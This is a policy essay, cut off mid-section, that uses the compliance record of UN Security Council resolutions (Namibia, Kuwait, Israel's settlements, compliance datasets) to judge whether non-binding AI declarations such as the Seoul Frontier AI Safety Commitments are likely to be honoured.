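# What Ignored UN Resolutions Show About Whether Non-Binding AI Declarations Will Be Honoured

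## How UN resolutions and AI declarations are supposed to work

The United Nations Security Council is a body of 15 states that can give orders to every UN member and back them with sanctions or armed force. An AI declaration is a public statement in which governments, or the companies that build advanced AI systems, set out how they mean to develop or govern the technology. Nobody is legally required to follow one. States have ignored many Security Council resolutions, and some people argue that this usually happened because a powerful country was the target or was protecting the target. They conclude that if states ignore even legally binding orders, governments and companies are unlikely to keep promises that aren't binding.

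### The Council and the veto

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia (in the former Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States are its five permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

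Under Article 27, a draft resolution needs nine votes in favour, and on non-procedural matters it also needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members can therefore veto such a draft by voting against it, however many others support it. Read literally, the phrase would also let a permanent member block a draft by abstaining, but the Council has long not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court, accepted that practice as settled.

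Two votes on 30 October 2026 show both halves of the rule. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, that Russia vetoed an American draft on the future of Western Sahara. The Council then voted on a Russian draft, which got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Because it fell short of the nine votes required, the United States did not need to use its veto.

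The great powers insisted on the veto from the start. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes it as the condition on which the UN was founded. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had faltered without American participation, and no great power wanted a majority of other states to commit it to enforcement it opposed. When smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, the US senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the draft to show them that defeating the veto would amount to tearing up the Charter. By the end of 2025 the five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, 155 of them Soviet or Russian and 94 American. Abolishing the veto would take an amendment that all five ratify, so it will probably remain.

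This history matters to the argument about AI because the Security Council's founders designed it so that it could not coerce a permanent member, or a state that a permanent member shields. Its failure to do so is therefore not a simple malfunction.

### Which resolutions bind

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This obligation covers only decisions, and much of what the Council can do is advisory. Under Chapter VI, for instance, it recommends ways to settle a dispute peacefully. Chapter VII gives it coercive powers once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If those would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 lets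 it turn to military action. The Council has no army, so it relies on forces that member states supply.

It isn't always obvious from a resolution's wording whether it contains a decision or a recommendation. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over, but it had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. The Council called for withdrawal, then set a deadline of 4 October 1969, and in 1970 declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. It then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

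The Court rejected two objections to treating these resolutions as binding. The first was that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The judges found nothing in the Charter to support this. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without qualification and stands outside Chapter VII, and it would be redundant if it covered only enforcement measures, because other articles already make those binding. The second objection was that the resolutions used the language of exhortation ("calls upon") rather than command. The Court held that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help to show its legal consequences. In this case the Council had expressly recalled members' obligations under Article 25. The Court concluded that the decisions bound every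 UN member, including states that had voted against them and states with no seat on the Council.

So "calls upon" can create a legal duty in the right context. The test is sensible but leaves much open to argument, so any count of ignored binding resolutions will depend partly on who classifies them.

The judges held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately. They also observed that labelling a situation illegal does not end it and can only be a first step. South Africa did not withdraw. Between 1974 and 1981, by Security Council Report's count, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. The three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing it would backfire. The Council did impose a mandatory arms embargo in 1977. Namibia became independent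 in 1990.

### Kuwait: the full sequence

The clearest example of enforcement that nobody blocked came the same year. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and that day the Council adopted resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw "immediately and unconditionally" to the positions its forces had held the day before. Fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen did not take part.

Four days later, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in *Resolution 661 (1990)*. The Council determined that Iraq had failed to comply and ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to cut off funds, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. It also set up a committee to examine how states were carrying out the sanctions and asked the UN Secretary-General for a first progress report within thirty days.

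Iraq still did not leave, so on 29 November the UN Security Council went to the last stage. Its *Resolution 678 (1990)* gave Iraq "one final opportunity", until 15 January 1991, to carry out all the earlier resolutions. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce them. According to UN Peacekeeping's *Iraq/Kuwait*, air attacks began on 16 January and a ground offensive on 24 February, and by midnight on 28 February all Iraqi forces were out of Kuwait.

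The Charter supplied a procedure, but it did not guarantee that no permanent member would protect Iraq or that an army would be available to fight. The roll-call in the UN Digital Library's *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* shows four permanent members in favour and China abstaining. China could have vetoed the resolution, and its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, explained before the vote that he could not support a text providing for military force, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The Soviet Union had once been Iraq's main arms supplier. According to the University of Groningen's *The Gulf War*, the UN would never have authorised the war without the new understanding between Washington and Moscow. A coalition of more than 30 nations was also ready to do the fighting.

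Kuwait also shows why it helps to separate compliance from effect. Compliance means that the addressee does what a text requires, for whatever reason. By that measure, Iraq was in breach of resolution 660 for almost seven months and then technically complied, because coalition forces had driven its troops out. Effect is the part of the addressee's conduct that would not have happened without the text, and it is much harder to establish. The demand in resolution 660 did not move Iraq by itself. Resolution 678 may well have helped to hold the coalition together, and the University of Groningen notes that the US Congress authorised the war three days before the UN deadline. But the United States had sent a major force to the region before the Council authorised anything, and the Council had already affirmed the right of collective self-defence in August, so the war could plausibly have happened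 without resolution 678.

Compliance and effect do not always go together. A company that promises to publish a safety policy it has already written will comply perfectly, but the promise will have had no effect. A government that pulls back half its troops because of a resolution demanding full withdrawal is still in breach, even though the resolution has had an effect. Outsiders can usually observe compliance, but they have to infer effect by asking what would have happened without the promise or resolution.

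### The General Assembly

In the Assembly, each UN member has one vote, no one has a veto, and important questions need a two-thirds majority. Apart from internal business such as the UN budget, the Assembly can mostly only discuss and recommend. It cannot order sanctions or the use of force. In the Namibia opinion, however, the Court held that the Assembly can sometimes make determinations with legal consequences, as it did when it ended the mandate.

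Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) describes the weight of General Assembly resolutions as "moral and political". The Assembly can make a state explain itself. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, and on 1 October 2026 it debated one that China and Russia had cast over Iran. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the purpose of these meetings as a public and accountable debate, without any power to override the veto.

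### AI declarations by states and pledges by companies

Legally, an AI declaration by governments is much closer to a General Assembly resolution than to a Security Council decision. The AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea led in May 2024, is a convenient example because it produced both a declaration by states and a pledge by companies.

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Seoul Declaration built on an earlier one from a summit at Bletchley Park in England and confirmed a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. For a state, "non-binding" means the text is not a treaty. The signatories do not ratify it or take on any duty that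 another state could enforce in court, and a later government can drop the policy without breaking international law.

The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was first agreed to by 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number at 20. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. The companies also agreed to assess risks before releasing a model, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

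The text describes these commitments as "voluntary". For a company, "non-binding" means that breaking the promise is not in itself an offence and carries no set penalty. Other law still applies. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may break domestic rules on honest dealing, and a legislature can turn a promise into a statute, but in both cases the legal duty comes from domestic law, not from the pledge.

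### From one record to the other

The strongest argument that AI declarations will be ignored starts with Security Council decisions, which have about as much legal force as an international text can have. Every UN member has agreed in advance to carry them out, and the Council can order embargoes and wars. Yet these decisions go unheeded when powerful members will not enforce them, as happened over Namibia for nearly twenty years. An AI declaration has no legal force and no sanctions or army behind it. Its most important addressees are leading governments and the companies based in their territory, the sort of actors that power tends to protect. On this argument, an AI declaration should be ignored even sooner than an unenforced Council decision.

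This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that both kinds of text work only if powerful states are willing to enforce them. The Council usually imposes a resolution on a target that has already decided to do the opposite. For example, Iraq was occupying Kuwait and South Africa was occupying Namibia, and neither wanted to leave. By contrast, a pledge is voluntary, and its maker often helps word it.

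That difference should raise compliance with pledges, since people mostly promise what they expect to do anyway. For the same reason, it should reduce how much pledges change behaviour. A better compliance record for AI pledges than for UN resolutions would therefore not show that pledges are the stronger instrument, because it could reflect only which promises companies and governments were prepared to make. This is called a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases available to study have already been filtered by the thing being studied.

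Four questions help to keep unlike cases apart.

1. Did the addressee agree to this demand? Joining the UN means accepting Article 25 in general, which is a long way from accepting an order to leave a particular territory. The Seoul companies agreed to the specific text.

2. How exact is the demand? "Withdraw all forces to the positions of 1 August" leaves little to interpret. Neither does publishing a document before a given summit. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high is a good deal looser, because each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate". The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, provided they explain the changes publicly.

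3. Who checks? For the sanctions on Iraq there was a committee with reports to examine. Even that kind of arrangement needs continuing support: in September 2026 a Russian and Chinese veto stopped the renewal of an expert panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, despite 11 votes in favour, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. The Seoul text has no inspector. Companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether they keep to their own frameworks.

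4. Who can impose a cost, and wants to? Both halves matter. Kuwait and Namibia look much alike on the first three questions: each target rejected the demand, the demand was precise, and anyone could see whether the troops had left. They part on this one. Over Kuwait, states with the means to act were willing to use them, while over Namibia three of the most capable states repeatedly vetoed action. For AI companies the obvious candidates are their home governments and the governments of large markets, which can legislate if they choose. When Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) put the question of mandatory commitments to the British government, the reply was that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". One press statement is thin evidence of what a government would do after a serious breach, but it gives no sign that Britain was then in a hurry to add a penalty.

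## How many Security Council resolutions go unimplemented

There is no settled figure for how many Security Council resolutions states have ignored. In 2002 an American professor listed 88 that states were then violating. A few years later, a research institute began scoring more than 1,500 separate demands that the Council had made in civil wars. The two projects measured different things, and neither gives a failure rate that applies directly to AI declarations.

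### A list of 88 violations

In the autumn of 2002 the US government argued for invading Iraq, partly on the grounds that Security Council resolutions had to be enforced. Zunes (2002) responded in *United Nations Security Council Resolutions Currently Being Violated* by listing 88 resolutions that other countries were violating, compared with about a dozen violated by Iraq.

Zunes, who taught at the University of San Francisco, kept the list fairly narrow. He included a resolution only if it told a particular government to do something or to stop doing something, which ruled out mere condemnations, resolutions addressed to every state and demands on rebel groups. He left out some technical texts that he felt unable to judge, and texts so ambiguous that a government could plausibly claim to have complied. The most famous of the ambiguous texts are resolutions 242 and 338, which set out the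 "land for peace" formula for the Arab-Israeli conflict. He also excluded lapsed cases, in which a state had defied the Council for years but the demand no longer applied, such as South Africa's occupation of Namibia and Indonesia's of East Timor. Zunes estimated that including those would double the number of violations.

The entries add up as follows:

| State | Resolutions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
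| Israel | 32 | Occupied territories, including Jerusalem |
| Turkey | 24 | Cyprus |
| Morocco | 16 | Western Sahara |
| Armenia | 4 | Occupied parts of Azerbaijan |
| Croatia | 4 | Rights and return of Serbs |
| Indonesia | 4 | Refugees and militias after East Timor's referendum |
| Sudan | 3 | Suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president |
| India and Pakistan | 1 | Nuclear weapons and missiles |

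Even this ranking depends on some choices. Ten of Turkey's 24 entries, all from 1996 or later, are labelled "Turkey/Cyprus" and mostly call for fewer foreign troops and less military spending on the island. Without them, Turkey has 14 and drops behind Morocco. At least three of Morocco's entries are also debatable because, by Zunes's summaries, they addressed both parties to the dispute. The other party was an independence movement, which his rules kept off the list. He also made small errors, such as dating three Western Sahara resolutions from 1975 to 1979. But he published his rules along with the entries, so anyone can check them.

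In a note above the list, an editor claimed that the "vast majority" of the governments in violation were close allies of the United States. This describes the resolutions better than the governments. Israel, Turkey and Morocco, which all had close military ties with the United States, account for 72 of the 88 resolutions (82%). But among the other governments, Sudan was under American sanctions, Armenia relied on Russia for protection, and India had no formal allies.

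Three American partners dominate Zunes's list, which fits the theory that states with powerful friends can safely defy the Council. The list can't establish that theory because it includes only violations. Testing it would also require knowing how often the Council made similar demands of states without a protector, and how many of those states complied. The three might also dominate the list simply because their disputes never ended and the Council kept returning to them.

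### What the 88 should be divided by

The newest resolution on the list is number 1435, so the 88 make up about 6% of the resolutions the Council had adopted by then. Doubling the 88 to account for lapsed cases and adding a dozen for Iraq would raise the share to roughly 13%. States did not necessarily implement the other 87%.

Many resolutions don't ask any particular government to change its behaviour. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Some extended UN missions, one reviewed the UN's peacebuilding work and another dealt with the role of young people in peace and security. Nobody can defy such texts as Iraq defied the order to leave Kuwait, so counting them makes the Council look more successful than it is. A fairer denominator would be the number of resolutions that made a clear demand of a named government,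 but Zunes did not count those.

Repetition, by contrast, inflates the figure. In more than half of his 88 summaries, Zunes describes the resolution as reiterating or reaffirming something the Council had already said. Ten of Turkey's entries, from resolution 354 in 1974 to resolution 440 in 1978, only repeat earlier resolutions. The number of violations therefore depends partly on how persistent the Council was, since a state that ignores a demand gets one entry if the Council makes it once and eleven if the Council repeats it ten times.

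### Scoring 1,531 demands

The International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, tried to fix some of these problems by counting demands instead of resolutions and by including those that parties obeyed. *Understanding Compliance With UN Security Council Resolutions in Civil Wars* (Mikulaschek, 2009) set out the method for the expert scorers. The dataset covers 1989 to 2003, when the Council adopted 367 resolutions containing 1,531 demands to the warring parties in 25 civil wars. These parties were governments, rebel groups and foreign states that had joined the fighting.

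The experts score each demand from 1 (little or no compliance) to 4 (full or almost full compliance). A party scores 2 if it complied in a minority of incidents or only with the less important parts of the demand, and 3 if it complied in most incidents or with the more important parts. The experts score every demand twice, for conduct in the first six months and in the first two years.

In one of Mikulaschek's examples, the Council demands that a rebel group withdraw its troops from a valley, then repeats the demand in another resolution two months later. The group leaves within ten to twelve days of the second resolution. The first demand gets a 3 because compliance came late, and the second gets a 4, so a single withdrawal produces two good scores. By the same logic, a group that never left would get another 1 each time the Council repeated the demand. Repetition still inflates the numbers,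 but the dataset flags repeated demands, so a researcher can separate them out.

The scale penalizes delay quite heavily. If the Council demands an immediate ceasefire and the parties fight for another six weeks before stopping for good, the guidelines suggest a score of 2 because the fighting did not end at once.

These scores measure compliance, not the resolution's effect, so a rebel group that stops shooting because it has run out of ammunition can score as well as one that stops because of the resolution. The experts also ignore whether the Council "invites" or "demands" something, since the dataset records the strength of the wording separately.

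*Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands* (Mikulaschek and Perry, 2012) lists many other variables in the data, including whether the party had already consented to the substance of the demand, whether anyone was monitoring it, whether sanctions or a threat of force stood behind it, and how far the permanent members agreed with each other. These are close to the four questions in the previous section. In principle, a researcher could use the data to test whether mandatory wording makes any difference once a party has consented and someone is checking. The answer would be some of the best evidence the UN record could offer about voluntary AI pledges.

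### What raises and lowers compliance

The institute's first report from the project, in 2010, did not contain compliance results. At the launch, transcribed in the International Peace Institute's *A New Study on the UN Security Council and Civil Wars* (2010), Mikulaschek hypothesized that compliance would be lower in more complicated conflicts and would depend partly on the UN's own commitment to its demands.

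Caro-Burnett and Weese (2023) later used the scores in *UN Security Council Elections as an Incentive for Compliance*, which they called the first quantitative examination of compliance with Council resolutions. They started from the idea that sanctions alone can't explain why states cooperate, so there must be some reward. The reward they considered was one of the ten elected seats on the Council.

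Their results fit that idea. Countries that faced greater demands were more likely to win a seat, and they complied with resolutions more in the run-up to their election than afterwards. The Council also asked more of countries that had not served recently and were due for a turn. The drop in compliance after the election is the most telling result because it counts against the obvious alternative, that the General Assembly simply elects countries that are cooperative by nature. Such countries should have kept cooperating once they had the seat.

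This is decent but probably not conclusive evidence that states will sometimes comply to win a reward, without anyone threatening them. The compliance data come from only 25 civil wars, and a country emerging from civil war can change course for reasons unrelated to the UN. Rwanda, one of the paper's examples, won its seat in 1993, a few months before the genocide. If the finding holds, it also shows a limit of such rewards, since good behaviour faded once states had received them.

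### Demands that repeat the parties' own promises

In about 44% of its demands to civil war parties, the Council only asked them to honour commitments they had already made in earlier agreements. This figure, from the 2010 launch, bears directly on AI pledges. The share ranged from every demand in the Central American peace process to none in the resolutions on civil wars in Azerbaijan, Iraq and Yemen in the early 1990s.

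In nearly half of these cases, the Council was telling a party to keep its word, which blurs the contrast between a resolution imposed on an unwilling target and a voluntary pledge. The figure doesn't show whether such demands were implemented more often than the others.

Speakers at the International Peace Institute disagreed about how to interpret it. Michael Doyle, a Columbia professor and former UN official, said that much of what the Council does is "nag". He took this as a sign of weakness, because promises that need repeating have usually been broken, but he conceded that returning to a problem is better than dropping it. Edward Luck, who chaired the event, saw nothing wrong with the Council backing agreements that the parties have reached themselves.

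Mikulaschek described several ways in which repetition might help. A resolution can show donors that the UN stands behind a peace process, and it can warn groups that stayed out that the process will go ahead without them. It can also make a painful compromise easier to defend at home, because a leader can present it as a response to the UN rather than a concession to a hated enemy. These mechanisms are plausible, but he presented them as possibilities, not findings.

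### Evidence that resolutions can have effects

If those mechanisms work, a resolution could do some good even when nobody fully complies with it. Two studies looked for such effects by examining what happened in a conflict rather than scoring compliance with each demand.

In *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start*, Beardsley, Cunningham and White (2015) studied whether Council action made civil war less likely in disputes over self-determination, in which a group within a state seeks more autonomy or independence. They found that diplomatic action aimed directly at a dispute lowered the likelihood of armed conflict, while force and sanctions worked more indirectly. In an earlier draft, which covered all such disputes from 1960 to 2005, they wrote that UN action could have a "substantial preventive effect".

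That counts against the view that Council texts matter only when backed by military force. The main difficulty is that the Council chooses which disputes to take up. Its diplomacy will look more effective than it is if the Council avoids disputes in which a permanent member has a stake and those happen to be the most dangerous, and less effective than it is if the Council concentrates on disputes that are already close to war.

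Hauenstein and Joshi's *Remaining Seized of the Matter* examines the period after a civil war when the parties have to carry out the agreement they signed. It argues that resolutions are an important tool for supporting peace at this stage, partly because the Council can use them quickly. They mainly require votes, rather than the money and troops needed for a new peacekeeping force.

### What never enters the record

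No permanent member appears on Zunes's list, probably because each can veto any resolution that would make demands of it, rather than because all five comply.

Some conflicts are filtered out before any vote. The International Peace Institute counted 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006, and the Council passed no resolution on 17 of them. Some of these may have lacked an international dimension, and regional organisations sometimes took the lead. But Mikulaschek also pointed to the veto, which had kept the Council away from conflicts on the permanent members' territory and in areas they considered vital. Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, found that the permanent members' interests also mattered when the Council set its agenda. Some conflicts reached the agenda within days, others took decades, and some never reached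 it.

Vetoes keep some drafts that reach a vote out of the count of unimplemented resolutions. Permanent members cast eight vetoes on seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. In 2025, according to Security Council Report, the United States vetoed two drafts on Gaza that all 14 other members supported. If those drafts had passed and Israel had ignored them, the count would be two higher.

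A veto can also remove the parts of a resolution that a state could violate, while the rest still passes. In February 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2774, a short American text imploring a swift end to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia vetoed two European amendments, one of which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognised borders. On the same day, the General Assembly passed its own version, which included that language and referred to Russia's "full-scale invasion". The Assembly can only make recommendations, but its text was more pointed because no single state could block it. An AI declaration that needs the agreement of every government signing it is more like the Council in this respect.

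The same filter applies, less strongly, to protected states. The United States voted for or abstained on all 32 of the Israeli entries on Zunes's list. It was willing to accept the wording of those resolutions, though not necessarily to enforce them. The drafts it vetoed probably included demands that Israel was even less likely to meet, so the resolutions that passed may understate how often a protected state would refuse to comply.

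There is also a bias the other way, because the Council mostly deals with situations that have already gone badly wrong. In a 2021 interview in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, *The United Nations Security Council & The Enforcement of International Law*, Mikulaschek repeated the common observation that most nations comply with most international rules most of the time. News coverage concentrates on egregious violations. A failure rate drawn from wars and occupations would therefore be a poor guide to how states treat easier requests, and some AI commitments, such as publishing a document, are fairly easy.

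These two biases don't cancel out neatly, because they affect different questions. Since the record is concentrated on hard cases, it understates how often states keep undemanding promises. It also contains too little evidence about the most powerful states, because the veto lets the five permanent members keep themselves out of it. Two of those five are the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

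## Israel: settlements, Jerusalem and Gaza

Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem, the Gaza Strip, Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights in the June 1967 war. Since then the Security Council has repeatedly told it to reverse its changes to Jerusalem's status and to stop settling its citizens on occupied land. Israel has refused both demands, and the United States has shielded it from any UN penalty. Israel tops Zunes's list with 32 entries. Nearly sixty years of resolutions make it a good case for studying what unenforced demands do and don't change.

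### What the Council asked for

Israel extended its law to East Jerusalem within weeks of the 1967 war. In resolution 252, of May 1968, the UN Security Council said such measures were invalid and called on Israel to rescind them, but Israel kept them.

In March 1979 the Council determined in resolution 446 that the settlements had no legal validity, and called on Israel not to move its own civilians into the occupied territories. It also set up a commission of three Council members to examine the settlements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Resolutions on the Mideast and North Africa*. Israel formally rejected the resolution and refused to cooperate with the commission. A year later, the UN Security Council deplored that refusal in *Resolution 465 (1980)*. The Council unanimously asked Israel to dismantle the existing settlements and stop building, according to ECF's *United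 Nations Security Council Resolution 465 (1980)*. It also called on all states not to give Israel any assistance specifically for settlements.

Two days after the unanimous vote, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States should have abstained, because he had approved a yes vote only on the understanding that all references to Jerusalem would be removed from the text. Wikipedia's *UN Security Council Resolution 465* quotes his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, accepting "full responsibility for the misunderstanding".

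That summer Israel's parliament passed a "basic law" making all of Jerusalem the country's capital. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 478 (1980)* declared the law null and void and asked states with diplomatic missions in the city to withdraw them. In the preamble, the Council noted that Israel had not complied with an earlier resolution on Jerusalem. It also reaffirmed its determination to examine "practical ways and means" of securing implementation, but it never imposed any.

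In December 2016 the Council repeated its demand that Israel stop all settlement activity, this time in resolution 2334.

| Resolution | Main demand on Israel | American vote | Settlers in the West Bank, outside East Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 (1968) | Undo changes to Jerusalem's status | Abstained | A few hundred at most |
| 446 (1979) | Stop moving civilians into occupied territory | Abstained | About 10,000 |
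| 465 (1980) | Stop building and dismantle settlements | In favour, then disavowed | About 12,000 |
| 478 (1980) | Rescind the Jerusalem law | Abstained | About 12,000 |
| 2334 (2016) | Cease all settlement activity | Abstained | About 400,000 |

More than 500,000 Israeli settlers now live in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem, roughly fifty times as many as when the UN Security Council passed resolution 446. East Jerusalem has more than 200,000, up from fewer than 10,000 in 1972. These numbers are rounded and come mainly from Israeli official statistics.

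Poor monitoring cannot be blamed for Israel's non-compliance, because the UN Secretary-General reports to the Council in detail every three months under resolution 2334. UN News (2025) reported that Israeli authorities advanced or approved some 20,810 settlement housing units between June and September 2025. For mid-March to mid-June 2026 the figure was 4,750, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2334 (2016)* (2026). Although this figure was lower, in the same period the Israeli cabinet approved 34 settlements in one decision, the most extensive such approval so far, including both new settlements and existing outposts that it legalised. In August Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, told the Council that the settlements were "not going anywhere", as Jaffa (2026) reported in *West Bank settlements ‘not going anywhere,’ Israeli envoy tells UN*.

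Israel has dismantled settlements elsewhere. It removed those in the Sinai in 1982 under its peace treaty with Egypt, and in 2005 it removed its 8,000 or so settlers from Gaza. Both withdrawals brought it closer to complying with resolution 465, but it made the first to secure the treaty and the second unilaterally, for reasons of security and demography. They are therefore better examples of compliance than of the resolution changing what Israel did.

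### The missing "the" in resolution 242

Resolution 242, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, set out the terms on which the occupation was supposed to end. It affirmed two principles: the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and an end to the state of war, with every state in the area entitled to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

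The English text refers only to "territories", without "the" or "all". Israel concludes that it may keep some of the land and need not leave any of it until its neighbours make peace. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the text, later defended the omission as deliberate because he considered the pre-war lines unsatisfactory as permanent borders. Arab governments read the resolution as requiring a full withdrawal. They point to its preamble, which stresses that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible, and to the French version, *des territoires occupés*, which more naturally means "from the occupied territories". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Arabs also argue that the text affirms that a Palestinian state should exist, although the word "Palestinian" never appears in it.

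Israel can say it has already largely complied, because it returned the Sinai, which made up around 90% of the captured land. Its opponents can say it is in breach as long as it holds the rest. Each side can also say it is waiting for the other to go first.

The vagueness was probably necessary for a unanimous vote. Governments drafting an AI declaration face the same trade-off, because a vaguer text attracts more signatures but leaves more room to claim compliance afterwards. The ambiguity helps to explain why Israel has not withdrawn from the West Bank. It does much less to excuse new settlements, because the Council asked Israel to stop building them regardless of where the final border would be.

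### How American protection works

The United States protects Israel most visibly through its veto. Roughly half of the 94 vetoes it had cast by the end of 2025 blocked draft resolutions critical of Israel.

An abstention can also protect Israel if the resolution carries no penalty. In February 2011 the Obama administration vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, though it said it agreed they were illegitimate. In December 2016 it abstained on resolution 2334, on the same subject, which passed by 14 votes to none. Construction continued after both votes. A resolution that only condemns does its target little harm, so Washington could let one pass to signal displeasure without exposing Israel to sanctions.

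Aid is the third part of the arrangement. In September 2016, three months before that abstention, the same administration signed an agreement to give Israel $38 billion in military aid over ten years, without requiring a settlement freeze. An Israeli government comparing the two decisions could reasonably conclude that it would not lose American support by ignoring the Council.

When Washington does apply pressure, Israel sometimes changes course. In 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly called for withdrawal instead. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted the invaders to withdraw and put heavy economic pressure on them. Britain and France left within weeks, and Israel left the Sinai and Gaza by March 1957. Three states, two of them permanent members of the Council, had complied with a non-binding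 resolution. American pressure probably explains most of that, although the Assembly's vote let them retreat with more dignity than if they had given in to Washington alone.

### The case for Israel and the United States

Israel's defenders argue that the Council holds it to a standard it applies to almost nobody else. In *An Analysis of United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2009), Gruenberg tried to show this by ranking the emotive and instructive words in every resolution up to the start of 2008 and matching them to their targets. He found that the Council had "deplored" Israel's conduct more often than the conduct of all other countries combined, and had used the word "censure" only for Israel. He also argued that the Council had passed a resolution on Israel's deportation of Palestinians but had not responded in the same way to a comparable event, Black September, the 1970 fighting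 in which Jordan killed and expelled Palestinians.

Gruenberg found unequal treatment during the Cold War, and his word counts are decent evidence of it. His paired comparisons are weaker evidence. He chose subjects partly because the Council had used contrasting wording about similar events, so he would find contrasts whether or not they were typical. He found that the Council also singled out one other state, South Africa. It too was occupying territory in defiance of repeated resolutions, so some of the attention may reflect how long both disputes lasted.

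He also quotes Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, who said in 2006 that supporters of Israel feel the UN judges it by standards not applied to its enemies, and that "too often this is true, particularly in some UN bodies". Annan did not single out the Security Council, and in the same speech he spoke of the outrage over Israel's occupation and its confiscation of Arab land.

American governments have made a related complaint about one-sided texts. In 2002 the US ambassador, John Negroponte, said that Washington would expect any resolution on the conflict to condemn Palestinian armed groups by name. Danon made a similar point in August 2026. According to Jaffa, he said that Palestinians had carried out 348 attacks in the West Bank in May, most of them stone-throwing, and that no Council member had mentioned them. He also said that extremist violence by settlers was falling. But the Israeli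 army's figures, which Jaffa cites, show that it rose by almost a third in 2025, and the Secretary-General's June report said settler attacks in 2026 were at the highest sustained level the UN had recorded.

The security argument is stronger. Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, Hamas seized control there two years later, and on 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from the territory that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Many Israelis conclude that leaving the West Bank without a reliable peace would risk something worse. This is a serious reason to keep an army in the West Bank, but a weaker reason to move civilians in, since soldiers then have to protect them.

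Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, 22 years after the Council demanded it in resolution 425, but more because of its losses in a guerrilla war than because of the resolution. Other parties have ignored the Council too. In resolution 1559 of 2004, and again in 2006, the Council called for Lebanon's militias, including Hezbollah, to be disarmed, but Hezbollah kept its weapons for many years afterwards. Resolution 2334 also asks both sides to refrain from incitement, and the June 2026 report describes officials of Fatah, the main Palestinian party in the West Bank, glorifying people who had attacked Israelis.

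These arguments show that the Council's agenda has been lopsided and that Israel is far from the only party to ignore the Council. They bear on whether the demands were fair, but Israel still did not carry them out, and its protector limited the consequences of refusing.

### Resolution 2728 and the word "non-binding"

On 25 March 2024, more than five months into the Gaza war, the Council passed resolution 2728 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. It demanded an immediate ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, leading to a lasting one, and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages.

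The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the resolution "nonbinding" in the Council chamber. A White House spokesman, John Kirby, said it would not affect Israel's ability to keep fighting Hamas. In 1980, the secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, had similarly said that Resolution 478's instruction on embassies had no binding force. Wikipedia's article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 478* quotes the American description of that resolution as "fundamentally flawed".

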